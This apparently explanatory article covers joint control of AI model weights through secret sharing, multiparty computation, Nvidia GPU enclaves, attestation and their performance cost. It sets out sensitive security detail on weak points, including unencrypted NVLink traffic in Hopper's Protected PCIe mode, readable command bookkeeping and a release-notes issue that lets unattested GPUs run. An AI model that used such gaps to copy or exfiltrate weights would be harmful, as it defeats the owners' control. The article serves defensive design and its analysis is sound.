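# Secure enclaves and multiparty computation for joint control of AI weights

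## What does joint control of AI weights have to prevent?

Under joint control, several states or organisations own an AI model together and can use it only when enough of them agree. The model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is a long computation in which the developer runs text and other data through the network, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which a computer multiplies a user's input through successive layers of weights to produce an answer. The program code around the weights is short and mostly well known, so anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model, retrain it or pass it on.

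Running a frontier model takes far fewer GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Governments can find a data center with 100,000 GPUs by its power supply alone, but a few GPUs could be hidden in a cupboard. The weights are also easy to move. Barnett puts those of the top openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit network link in under fifteen minutes.

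A single leaked copy ends joint control permanently. Deletion can't restore it, because no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. During ordinary training, developers hold many instances of the weights on different machines and save checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model) throughout the run, so protection has to start with the first training step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief can remove the safeguards and redistribute the altered model.

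A partner who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the others may not find out for years, if ever, whereas they would notice if a partner seized a jointly owned satellite. Whoever receives a piece of information controls its use from then on, and usually no technical limit stops them from sharing it further. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this the copy problem.

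### Who proposes joint control

The usual motive for joint control is cost. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the computing cluster behind it from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They argue that mid-sized economies can reach the frontier only by pooling computers, researchers and data, and that the alternative is dependence on American or Chinese suppliers who can restrict the service or cut it off. Within any such partnership, the members that helped pay for the machines have the same worry about the member that houses them. Bluemke and colleagues add a motive unrelated to pooling. A company could share control of its model with an outside body to prove that it follows a rule, since that body would then know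 how and when the model runs.

The most concrete plan for the weights is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that built up the first international network of communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. If the technology allows it, nobody could decrypt the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Half the data centers would be in the United States and half in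 other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

Forethought says the encryption and the kill switches are both meant to guard against defection by the United States, such as seizing the data centers once AGI exists. The encryption requires six of the nine founders to agree before anything starts, while a kill switch lets a single founder stop what is already running. Neither measure can recover a copy of the weights that someone has already made.

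The plan's decryption rule also doesn't match its voting rule. Major decisions, including deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could block any major decision. But the decryption rule counts only founders, so six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without the United States. Designers could fix this by giving the United States a key share that every decryption requires, but the other founders would presumably want something in return for that veto.

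Forethought describes all this as work in progress. *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same text, acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might refuse the kill switches. It offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the GPUs and can destroy only its own. The author has also grown more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all, according to another footnote.

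Other proposals require joint approval before a training run starts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes AI chips that begin processing only when every party has cryptographically signed the workload. It compares this with permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorised people have acted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that the states that make advanced chips build in this feature, which it describes as "akin to distributing a veto".

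Sastry and colleagues warn that a veto gives each holder great power over everyone else's projects, and that well-meant veto rights have blocked desirable progress before. The signatories would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, although its details may be commercial or state secrets. They call the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. Two years later, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still found no prototype. Ansari's open questions include who should sign, how the signatories should manage their keys, and what happens when one of them does not respond.

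Even if joint signing of training runs worked, it would control only the chips that do the training. The owners could decide together which models are trained, but once a run ends, a few GPUs outside the scheme are enough to use the weights. The owners would still need a way to keep control of them.

### Secret sharing, and the gap it leaves

Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing for dividing control of the weights. The method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

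Suppose three custodians (the states or organisations whose consent counts) want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 42. The quorum, the smallest number who must agree, is two, and the scheme is 2-of-3. They take a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and give it a random slope, say 15:

f(x) = 42 + 15x

The first custodian receives f(1) = 57, the second f(2) = 72 and the third f(3) = 87. Any two of them can recover the line and read off its value at x = 0:

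- From 57 and 72, the slope is 15, and 57 − 15 = 42.
- From 72 and 87, the slope is 15, and 72 − 2 × 15 = 42.
- From 57 and 87, two steps apart, the slope is 30 / 2 = 15, and 57 − 15 = 42.

A custodian with only the 57 knows one point, and a line through that point can cross the axis anywhere. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 57; if it were 50, the slope would be 7. Real schemes do the arithmetic on remainders after division by a prime number, because with ordinary numbers a share can reveal something about the secret's size. With the prime 101 the three shares stay the same, and each possible secret from 0 to 100 goes with exactly one slope. The 57 therefore gives its holder no reason to prefer one secret over another, however much computing power they have. A larger quorum needs a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola gives a 3-of-n scheme, and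 Forethought's quorum of six founders out of nine would need a polynomial of degree five.

Each share is as large as the secret, so nine custodians who shared a terabyte of weights directly would store nine terabytes in total. Encrypting the weights once with a short key and sharing only the key is simpler. The owners can then keep as many copies of the encrypted file as they like, anywhere. The custodians also have to decide who chooses the line, because whoever picks the secret and the slope knows the key and every share. Some protocols let the custodians generate the shares together, so that no machine holds the whole key at the start.

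All of this protects the weights only in storage. To run the model, an ordinary computer needs the weights in its memory so that it can multiply the user's input by them. The quorum therefore sends in its shares, and the machine rebuilds the key and decrypts the file. A complete, readable copy of the weights then exists on that machine for as long as the model runs. With secret sharing alone, an administrator who copies the memory once can use the weights from then on without the quorum's consent.

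### Consent to a session and consent to every computation

One way to require agreement from enough custodians is to have them approve a session. The simplest example in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a computer that executes nothing until several users have entered their passwords. After that, the machine runs on its own, and the custodians have to trust it to do what they agreed to and to erase the weights afterwards.

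A stricter form of joint control requires each party's consent to every forward and backward pass. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 2018) examines whether parties can train a model together under this condition. A forward pass runs data through the network from input to output. A backward pass, used in training, carries the error back through the layers to determine how to change each weight. A language model needs a forward pass for every word or word fragment it writes, so a single page of text takes several hundred.

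No official would read and approve several hundred requests per page, so in practice a custodian's server would consent automatically by doing its part of the calculation. The custodian would gain the power to withdraw, because the model stops at the next pass once that server stops. This matters most in training, where one session can last for months and each backward pass changes the weights that the custodians own. A member who approved the start of a run may not approve of the model it has produced by week ten. The drawback is that every custodian whose part is needed has to stay online all the time, and a broken cable has the same effect as a refusal. Sessions can also be short, and asking for fresh consent every hour is a compromise between approving a long session once and consenting to every pass.

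*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "shared model governance" for training or inference that requires all parties to agree. Unanimity is the highest possible quorum, and it gives each custodian a veto. If the parties protect the weights with a key that needs every share, losing one share makes the model permanently unusable. A lower quorum avoids both problems but lets a smaller group act without the rest. In a 6-of-9 scheme, any four members can block use of the model, and any six can run it against the wishes of the other three.

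### Whom the owners have to fear

The mildest case is a single member that cheats. It holds one share, has inside knowledge of the system and wants to use the model alone. Secret sharing prevents it from doing so as long as the weights stay in storage.

Members who collude can pool their shares. The mathematical protection still holds if they are fewer than the quorum, but a group that reaches the quorum can do anything the rules allow a quorum to do, including in secret. Some methods depend more on the members' honesty than the quorum suggests. Martic and colleagues note that, with three or more parties, the guarantee of multiparty computation holds only while the parties do not collude. Owners who choose a design are therefore also guessing which members might later collude.

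The host state, where the computers are located, is a far stronger opponent. It can send soldiers into the data center, keep the machines for as long as it likes and have its best laboratories examine them. It is normally also a custodian, so it already holds a share. Barnett warns that a developer may try to extract weights from its own secure hardware, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider. A host state that controls the developer has the same advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the weights at a small number of sites and protecting them against insiders in a way that another party can verify. Forethought's division of the data centers between the United States and the other founders would still leave a host state, and would create several if a full copy ran at each site.

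A chipmaker could compromise the machines without entering the building, because it designs the processor, builds secret keys into it and signs the low-level software that the processor accepts. A hidden weakness could expose every machine of that type. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce agreed rules, the parties must be able to trust that the hardware contains no backdoors for secret surveillance or control. A chipmaker also answers to its own government. Nvidia, which makes the most important GPUs here, is American. In Forethought's plan, the United States would therefore host half of the machines and could also pressure the company that designed their GPUs.

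An outside thief works for no member and may be another state's intelligence service. Joint projects give the thief more targets, and Forethought lists the larger number of actors as a drawback of an international project because it could make security harder. A thief who steals the encrypted file and one share still can't use the weights. A better target is a machine running the model, where the thief faces the same protections that a cheating member or a host state would.

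### The designs

The designs all try, in different ways, to keep the weights under joint control while the model runs. None of them controls what people learn from the outputs of authorised use, a problem that Bluemke and colleagues separate from hiding the inputs of a computation.

The owners can require that the weights be decrypted only inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Threshold key release builds on enclaves by having each custodian send a key share only after checking which device and software is requesting it. Multiparty computation (MPC) needs no trusted machine, because the custodians' computers exchange messages and calculate on shares of the weights without ever combining them. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets one computer run the model on encrypted weights, and the custodians then jointly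 decrypt the answer. Model splitting gives each custodian different layers of the network unencrypted. It adds little overhead, but it protects the owners only as far as the missing layers are hard to retrain, which the DeepMind experiments tried to measure. Wherever the weights are in one place, the owners can also add shared guards, seals, and casings that erase the keys when someone breaks in.

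## How does a GPU enclave hide weights from the people who run the machine?

Secret sharing leaves the decrypted weights exposed to any administrator who copies the server's memory. A technician could also record them on their way to the GPU by connecting an analyser to the PCIe bus, the standard link between the CPU and the GPU. Such analysers are common in the industry, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). An enclave has to block both attacks while the operator still controls the machine.

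On an AI server, the enclave has to span both the GPU and the CPU, because Nvidia's GPU confidential computing works only with a CPU enclave from Intel or AMD. Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and continued it with Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. The company publishes few specifications, so the most detailed account of how it works comes from outside researchers. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University intercepted the exchanges between Nvidia's drivers and an H100, then compared them with the company's patents and open-source driver code.

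### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The hypervisor, the program that creates and manages them, can normally read their memory. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this. The CPU generates a separate key for each confidential virtual machine, keeps it inside the chip, and encrypts whatever that machine writes to its private memory. It also blocks all other software on the server from that memory. Someone who taps the memory modules gets only ciphertext. The data is readable inside the CPU, because the CPU has to calculate with it.

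TDX protects the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares it with SGX, an older Intel enclave that isolates a single program. The paper finds TDX much easier to use because ordinary AI software runs on it without changes, but users have to trust an entire operating system and its services. TDX also doesn't encrypt the disk, so users have to do that in software. This adds little work for joint owners of weights, who would keep the file encrypted anyway.

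The hypervisor still creates the virtual machine, so a dishonest operator could start one with altered software inside. To expose this, the CPU takes the data it loads at the start and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of that data changes. The owners can later compare this hash with the one they expect.

### Closing off the GPU

The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode with a setting that takes effect only at the next reset. As the GPU restarts, a small security processor on the chip verifies Nvidia's signature on the firmware (the low-level software that runs the GPU) before loading it, so modified firmware doesn't start.

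The GPU then blocks most of the access that a host normally uses to control it. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main control window from the host, as an attacker might. In normal mode, 7.94 percent returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent returned zero and only 1,042 positions returned a non-zero value. Nvidia needs some of these to manage the card, but it hasn't published what they all do, and the researchers ask it to explain them. The GPU also stops the host from accessing a large part of the card's memory, called the compute protected region, where the weights will go.

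Next, the Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret using a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret hidden from anyone reading their messages. On an H100, they derive 44 session keys from this secret, with different keys for different engines on the chip and for each direction of data transfer.

### The journey of the weights

Once both processors are ready and the virtual machine has checked the GPU, the weights travel as follows:

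1. The virtual machine reads the encrypted file from the disk. The operator can copy this file but can't use it.
2. The virtual machine decrypts the file with the owners' key. The readable weights are now in its private memory, which the CPU encrypts on its way to the memory modules.
3. The driver encrypts the weights again, piece by piece, with a session key and places them in a bounce buffer. This is a stretch of ordinary memory that the GPU and the hypervisor can both read. The detour is necessary because the GPU has no access to the virtual machine's private memory.
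4. A copy engine, the part of the GPU that moves data, fetches each piece over the PCIe bus, decrypts it and writes it to the protected region.
5. The GPU's cores multiply the user's input by the weights, with both in the clear.

The encryption in steps 3 and 4, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, also protects against tampering. Every message carries a tag that only a holder of the key can compute, so the receiver can tell if a message was changed. Sender and receiver each count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker records a valid message and resends it, the counts don't match and decryption fails.

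Answers return the same way in reverse. The copy engine encrypts whatever leaves the protected region, and once the computing cores have accessed protected data, the hardware stops them from writing outside that region. An unauthorized command to copy the weights out should therefore produce only ciphertext.

The weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. This is the one route that Gu and colleagues could not inspect, because CUDA's central parts are closed. They saw CUDA request session keys and call an encryption library, but they describe their account of what happens next as "reasoned speculation". Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, supply some of the missing evidence in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. While 8.25 gibibytes moved from a B200 GPU to the CPU, they monitored the decryption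 function and counted 17,505 calls that handled 8.44 gibibytes in total. That is good evidence that bulk data crosses the bus encrypted, although weights are loaded in the opposite direction, from the CPU to the GPU.

### What Blackwell encrypts and Hopper does not

A server with Blackwell GPUs encrypts data in four places: the CPU's memory, bulk copies over the PCIe bus, the command channel, and the links between GPUs. The weights pass through the first two on their way to the GPU.

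The command channel carries the CPU's instructions to the GPU, such as which program to launch and where its data is. Hopper also encrypts this channel, but only partly. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 driver encrypts the content of its management commands and leaves the surrounding bookkeeping readable, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. A hostile host could follow the activity and perhaps make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The commands that wipe memory are signed but readable, and the signals that report their completion are unprotected. The host could also infer something about transfer sizes from transfer times. None of these gaps exposed the weights. The researchers reported them all to Nvidia and recommend encrypting the bookkeeping too.

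The generations differ most in NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so several GPUs each hold a part and constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink. At first, Nvidia allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine, which limited memory to 80 gigabytes on the H100s that Gu and colleagues tested. It later added a mode for Hopper, Protected PCIe, that gives one virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them. In this mode, the GPUs send data to one another unencrypted, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

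NVIDIA explains in its introduction to the mode that NVLink lies outside the trust boundary, so the GPUs ought to encrypt everything they send over it. On Hopper, the copy engines would have to do that encryption, which would slow some workloads, so NVIDIA changed the security model to trust the links instead.

In the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* on the company's developer forum, a customer asked whether a physical attack could expose this traffic. The answer was yes, although an attacker would face obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so analysers for it are hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might corrupt data or slow the machine enough for the user to notice. These obstacles may be reassuring if the attacker is a dishonest technician, but much less so if it is a host state, which could keep the server for months and might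 build its own analyser.

The eavesdropper would see intermediate results, not the file of weights. But these results can reveal what users typed. And because much of a network is plain multiplication by weights, someone who recorded enough inputs and outputs of a layer could in principle solve for its weights.

Blackwell's NVLink encryption hardware runs at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performance NVLink encryption?* Software support came later. Nvidia's August 2025 white paper describes eight Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine with encrypted NVLink, but the software still allowed only one, according to that month's release notes. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s with the encryption on.

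The change also lets an enclave hold a larger model. Barnett estimated that the top openly released models were about one terabyte. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 640 gigabytes, so a model that size would need at least two servers. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the whole model in one encrypted domain.

| | H100, one GPU | H100, eight GPUs (Protected PCIe) | B200, up to eight GPUs |
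|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Bulk copies over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Content of commands | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | Not in use | **Unencrypted** | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, isolated | Unencrypted, isolated | Probably unencrypted, isolated |

Nvidia also designed Blackwell to work without bounce buffers. With a suitable CPU, the GPU could read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both generations, and Asad and Grunseid found them in use with a later version.

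The owners have to protect traffic between servers themselves. In confidential mode, a GPU can't pass data directly to a network card because Nvidia doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, the feature that allows this (NVIDIA operations guide, 2025). The data has to go through the virtual machine, which can encrypt it before sending it on. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would consist of at least 12,500 separate enclaves of eight GPUs, and the owners would have to check all of them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a larger protected domain for the next generation, Vera Rubin, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

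### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Nvidia's H100 hides weights by controlling access to its memory. The GPU's firewall keeps the host and other devices out of a protected region, and the copy engines encrypt what leaves it. Nvidia left the high-bandwidth memory itself unencrypted, on the grounds that these chips sit in the same package as the processor, where common tools for tapping a connection can't reach them. Published descriptions disagree on this point. Gu and colleagues write, correctly for the H100, that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory for the GPU to process them, while Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there.

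The B200 most likely works as the H100 does, but the evidence for it is less direct. Nvidia's release notes mention encryption between GPU and memory for only one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 server card, whose memory they describe as external, and not for the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer once to keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but their white paper never describes such a mechanism, and the keys it explains protect data in transit. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not audit any security property, so their sentence is weak evidence on this point.

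An attacker who opened the package and probed the memory while the model was running could read the weights. Nvidia excludes such "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the system is meant to withstand. Gu and colleagues consider these attacks technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

### How the owners check the machine from a distance

The owners should not send a decryption key until they know what will receive it, and they can't take the operator's word for that. Attestation gives them a statement signed by the hardware. On a CPU with Intel's TDX, the processor reports the hash of the virtual machine's initial software and any data that the machine has added since. A special Intel enclave checks and signs this report (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). The GPU produces its own report, with up to 64 hashes of its firmware and settings. It signs the report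 with a key derived from a secret burned into the chip and from measurements of the firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam and colleagues' system for proving facts about how someone trained or ran a model, puts the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's report so a distant checker can verify the two together.

A signature is useful only if the checker knows whose key made it. Each GPU therefore comes with a chain of five certificates, and the key in each one signs the next. In order, they cover Nvidia's root key, the keys for the GPU model, the production stage and the individual chip, and the key that signed the report. The checker starts from its own copy of the root certificate, since a compromised driver might supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia service whether any of the others have been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's list of correct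 hashes and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready for work, and the owners can send the key for the weights.

### Everything that has to work

The weights stay secret only if all of the following hold:

- **The CPU maker's chip and firmware.** Intel or AMD must have built the isolation and memory encryption correctly. A flaw here is enough to expose the weights, because they pass through the virtual machine in readable form before they reach the GPU.
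- **The CPU maker's signing keys.** Anyone who obtained them could forge a report and receive the owners' key on a machine with no protection.
- **Nvidia's chip and firmware.** At least four engines on the GPU share the work of booting, key exchange, attestation and encryption. Their firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues could not even establish which of two engines sets up confidential mode.
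- **Nvidia's signing keys.** These are the key in each GPU, the root key above it and the keys that sign firmware. Nvidia also publishes the list of correct hashes, so it could sign harmful firmware and then list it as genuine. Attestation offers no defence against that.
- **Nvidia's online services.** A checker relies on them for revocations and reference hashes, even if the owners run the checking program themselves.
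- **The guest software.** This includes the operating system, the drivers, CUDA, the encryption library and the program that runs the model. Any of them could read the weights and send them out over the network, and the enclave would hide the theft from the operator as well as it hides everything else.

The guest software also has to carry out the attestation check. Nvidia offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables performance counters, which can leak information about what the GPU is doing. A proper attestation fails in this mode, but Nvidia's release notes list a known issue in which the GPU is already marked as ready, so a virtual machine that skipped the check would run normally. For a jointly owned model, the custodians would have to read the guest software, agree on one exact version and accept only its hash.

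In return, they no longer have to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the PCIe bus or, on Blackwell, NVLink. They also don't have to trust the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use to control the server remotely. In confidential mode, the controller can still read the GPU's health but can't access the data.

The enclave does not keep the model available. An operator can cut the power or the network at any time, and Nvidia and the CPU makers explicitly exclude this from their guarantees. A host state could therefore stop the model regardless of what the quorum had decided. If it cut the power, it would be left with the encrypted file, because the GPU's session keys are lost when the GPU resets or the virtual machine shuts down.

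## How much do enclaves slow inference and training?

Enclaves barely slow matrix multiplication, because the GPU's cores work on unencrypted numbers. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured it on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8 percent of its unprotected speed. But protected GPUs serving a language model to users processed 13 to 27 percent less text per second. They lose this time communicating with the CPU and with each other. The loss depends on how often the software makes them communicate, so published figures for Blackwell chips range from under 1 percent to about half.

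### Eight GPUs, with and without protection

The most detailed benchmark of Blackwell is by Asad and Grunseid, who ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200 GPUs, once with the GPU's confidential mode and Intel's TDX on and once with both off. Both runs used the same disks, model files and GPUs. They restarted the machine before each run because an earlier test, on a GPU that previous jobs had left in a bad state, had shown a 16 percent loss on a workload that really loses 2 percent.

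Their main model, MiniMax-M2.7, has 229 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of them, about 6 billion, for each token (a word or word fragment). The researchers sent it 32 requests at once, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. Protection reduced throughput by about 3 percent on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four. Both figures are based on medians of five runs, because single runs varied by about two percentage points.

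The table gives lost throughput for serving and added time per step for training.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Serving, one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Serving, one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Serving the 229-billion-weight model, four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Serving the 229-billion-weight model, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training a mixture of experts (43 billion weights), eight GPUs | 11% |
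| Training a conventional model (41 billion weights), eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| The same model with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Asad and Grunseid put the training slowdown at 10 to 13 percent and treat the 8-bit run as a setup to avoid. If the whole cost of a run rose in proportion, the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading run of 2028 would grow by $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion. Homomorphic encryption is far slower and can slow a computation up to 10,000 times, according to Chrapek and colleagues. The 10 to 13 percent figure covers only the traffic inside one server.

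### The cost of each command

Each calculation on the GPU starts with a command from the CPU over the encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a command takes 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45, or about 12 more. When the serving program vLLM ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for eight requests at once, it sent about 185 commands per step, where a step generates one token for each request. At 12 microseconds per command, the expected delay is 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured delay was 2.28. Each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, so throughput fell by a third.

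Software can remove most of this delay because the commands hardly change from one step to the next. Nvidia's CUDA software can record a sequence of commands on the GPU as a graph, which the CPU replays with a single command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sends 181 commands per step. Protection made it take 2.41 times as long when it sent the commands separately, but 1.04 times as long when it replayed them as one graph. vLLM records its graph in pieces, with a break at every attention layer (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another), so 185 commands remain. Larger batches also help, because the delay per step is the same however many requests share the step. The researchers expect vLLM's overhead to fall towards 15 percent at the batch sizes of a busy service.

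The 34 to 39 percent loss has a related cause. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens to the CPU. Normally this copy runs in the background while the next step starts. In confidential mode it goes through the bounce buffer, and the scheduler has to wait for it. With an 8-billion-weight model, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57 percent at the highest load. Letting a separate thread do the waiting cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed. With the same fix, a 72-billion-weight model stayed within 1 percent of its unprotected throughput at every load, though one combination of long prompts and long answers still lost 6.5 percent.

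In June 2026 the patch was not yet standard in the common serving programs, so owners who installed one unmodified would get the larger slowdown. Custodians who approve the guest software by its hash would have to review and approve each such change to it.

Twelve microseconds is the minimum. When Asad and Grunseid grouped all eight GPUs in one protected partition, each command took about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found a similar jump from one B300 GPU to several. They could not explain it and said that only Nvidia could. Graphs help even more on several GPUs because each command they eliminate saves more time.

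Confidential mode has two smaller drawbacks for operating the machine. It disables the GPU's profiling tools and fine-grained timers, so engineers have to tune a slow workload without them. It also slows loading. Weights moved from the CPU to a B200 at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6, so a terabyte would take nearly five minutes instead of 20 seconds. The owners could cut that to well under a minute by loading part of the model onto each of the eight GPUs at once, which makes hourly sessions practical even if each session reloads the model.

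### The cost of traffic between GPUs

Tensor parallelism, the usual way to spread a large model over several GPUs, gives each GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs then add up their partial results after each layer, in an operation called an all-reduce. On Blackwell, they encrypt everything they exchange. Asad and Grunseid measured a bandwidth loss of 11 to 12 percent when the copy engines moved the data and 18 percent when the computing cores did. They reported a 10 percent loss for a full all-reduce, but their own figures (156 gigabytes per second, down from 185) give 16 percent. Short messages took about four times as long, 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

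No graph or patch can remove the overhead of encrypting data sent between GPUs. One replay can replace many repeated commands, but each partial result is new data that another GPU needs. A larger batch doesn't reduce the relative slowdown either, because it produces proportionally more data to encrypt.

Operators can arrange the work so that the GPUs exchange less data. Using four GPUs for MiniMax-M2.7 instead of eight halved the overhead and kept 94 percent of the throughput. Operators can also spread whole requests and whole experts across the GPUs instead of slicing the attention layers. A 397-billion-weight model that ran this way lost 11 percent with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 2 percent with prompts of about 32,000. When MiniMax's attention layers were sliced between two GPUs, the loss rose from 9 to 14.5 percent over the same range of prompt lengths.

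Enclaves also slow inference more when answers are short, because a model processes its prompt in one burst, with heavy traffic between the GPUs, and then writes its answer token by token with very little. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, they slowed MiniMax by 14 percent when its answers were 256 tokens long and by about 1 percent when they were 2,048. A jointly owned model that mostly sorted documents into categories would therefore slow down more than one that wrote long reports.

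Verma and Drean's measurements suggest that encryption is only part of the reason. Nvidia's older H200 doesn't encrypt NVLink, yet confidential mode adds 9 to 13 microseconds to each exchange, nearly the same as the 10 to 15 on a Blackwell B300. They attribute this delay to the GPU's closed firmware, which does some preparation before every exchange. Blackwell is also slowed by its switches. The switches between GPUs can normally do the additions in an all-reduce, but Nvidia placed Blackwell's outside the trust boundary, so they can't decrypt the partial results to add them. The GPUs have to pass the results around and add them instead. Nvidia might speed up its firmware, but the switches' inability to do the additions follows from the security design.

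Training overhead stays above 10 percent because the GPUs exchange data throughout each step, whereas in inference they exchange little while the model writes its answer. The 24 percent overhead in the 8-bit run is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication makes up more of it. But even without protection, their 8-bit steps took longer than their 16-bit steps (14.5 seconds against 13.95).

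### Measurements by others

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. Both that company and Nvidia benefit from low overhead figures. Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which is towards the favourable end of its own results. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs customers' models in enclaves, yet they published some of the highest overheads, mainly with unadapted vLLM. With Nvidia's adapted serving engine, the delay between tokens grew by as little as 1 percent.

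The two studies of the older H100 come from outside this business, though Intel supported the one by Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich, which used a single small model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from the Mozilla company Anonym, reports throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent at a fixed rate of requests, but measures them against the slower, protected speed. Measured against normal speed, the losses are 15 and 17 percent.

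| Study | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU, TDX | Serving a 7-billion-weight model | 6–11% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Serving a 7-billion-weight model | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Serving models of 7 and 30 billion weights | 15–17% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Serving a 397-billion-weight model, adapted software | 1–7.5% |
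| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Serving Kimi K2.6, unadapted software | 30–48% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model | 21–30% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Fine-tuning a 31-billion-weight model | 18–32% |

The serving figures mostly agree if adapted and unadapted software are considered separately. Owners can expect to lose a few percent of performance once they have tuned their software. Before that, the 15 to 25 percent extra capacity that Wang and colleagues advise reserving is sensible for a single H100 but too little for a lightly loaded group of eight Blackwells. Some common ways of speeding up a model also work badly in an enclave. Speculative decoding, for example, guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, which requires extra transfers between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it roughly tripled the overhead on one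 GPU, to about 70 percent.

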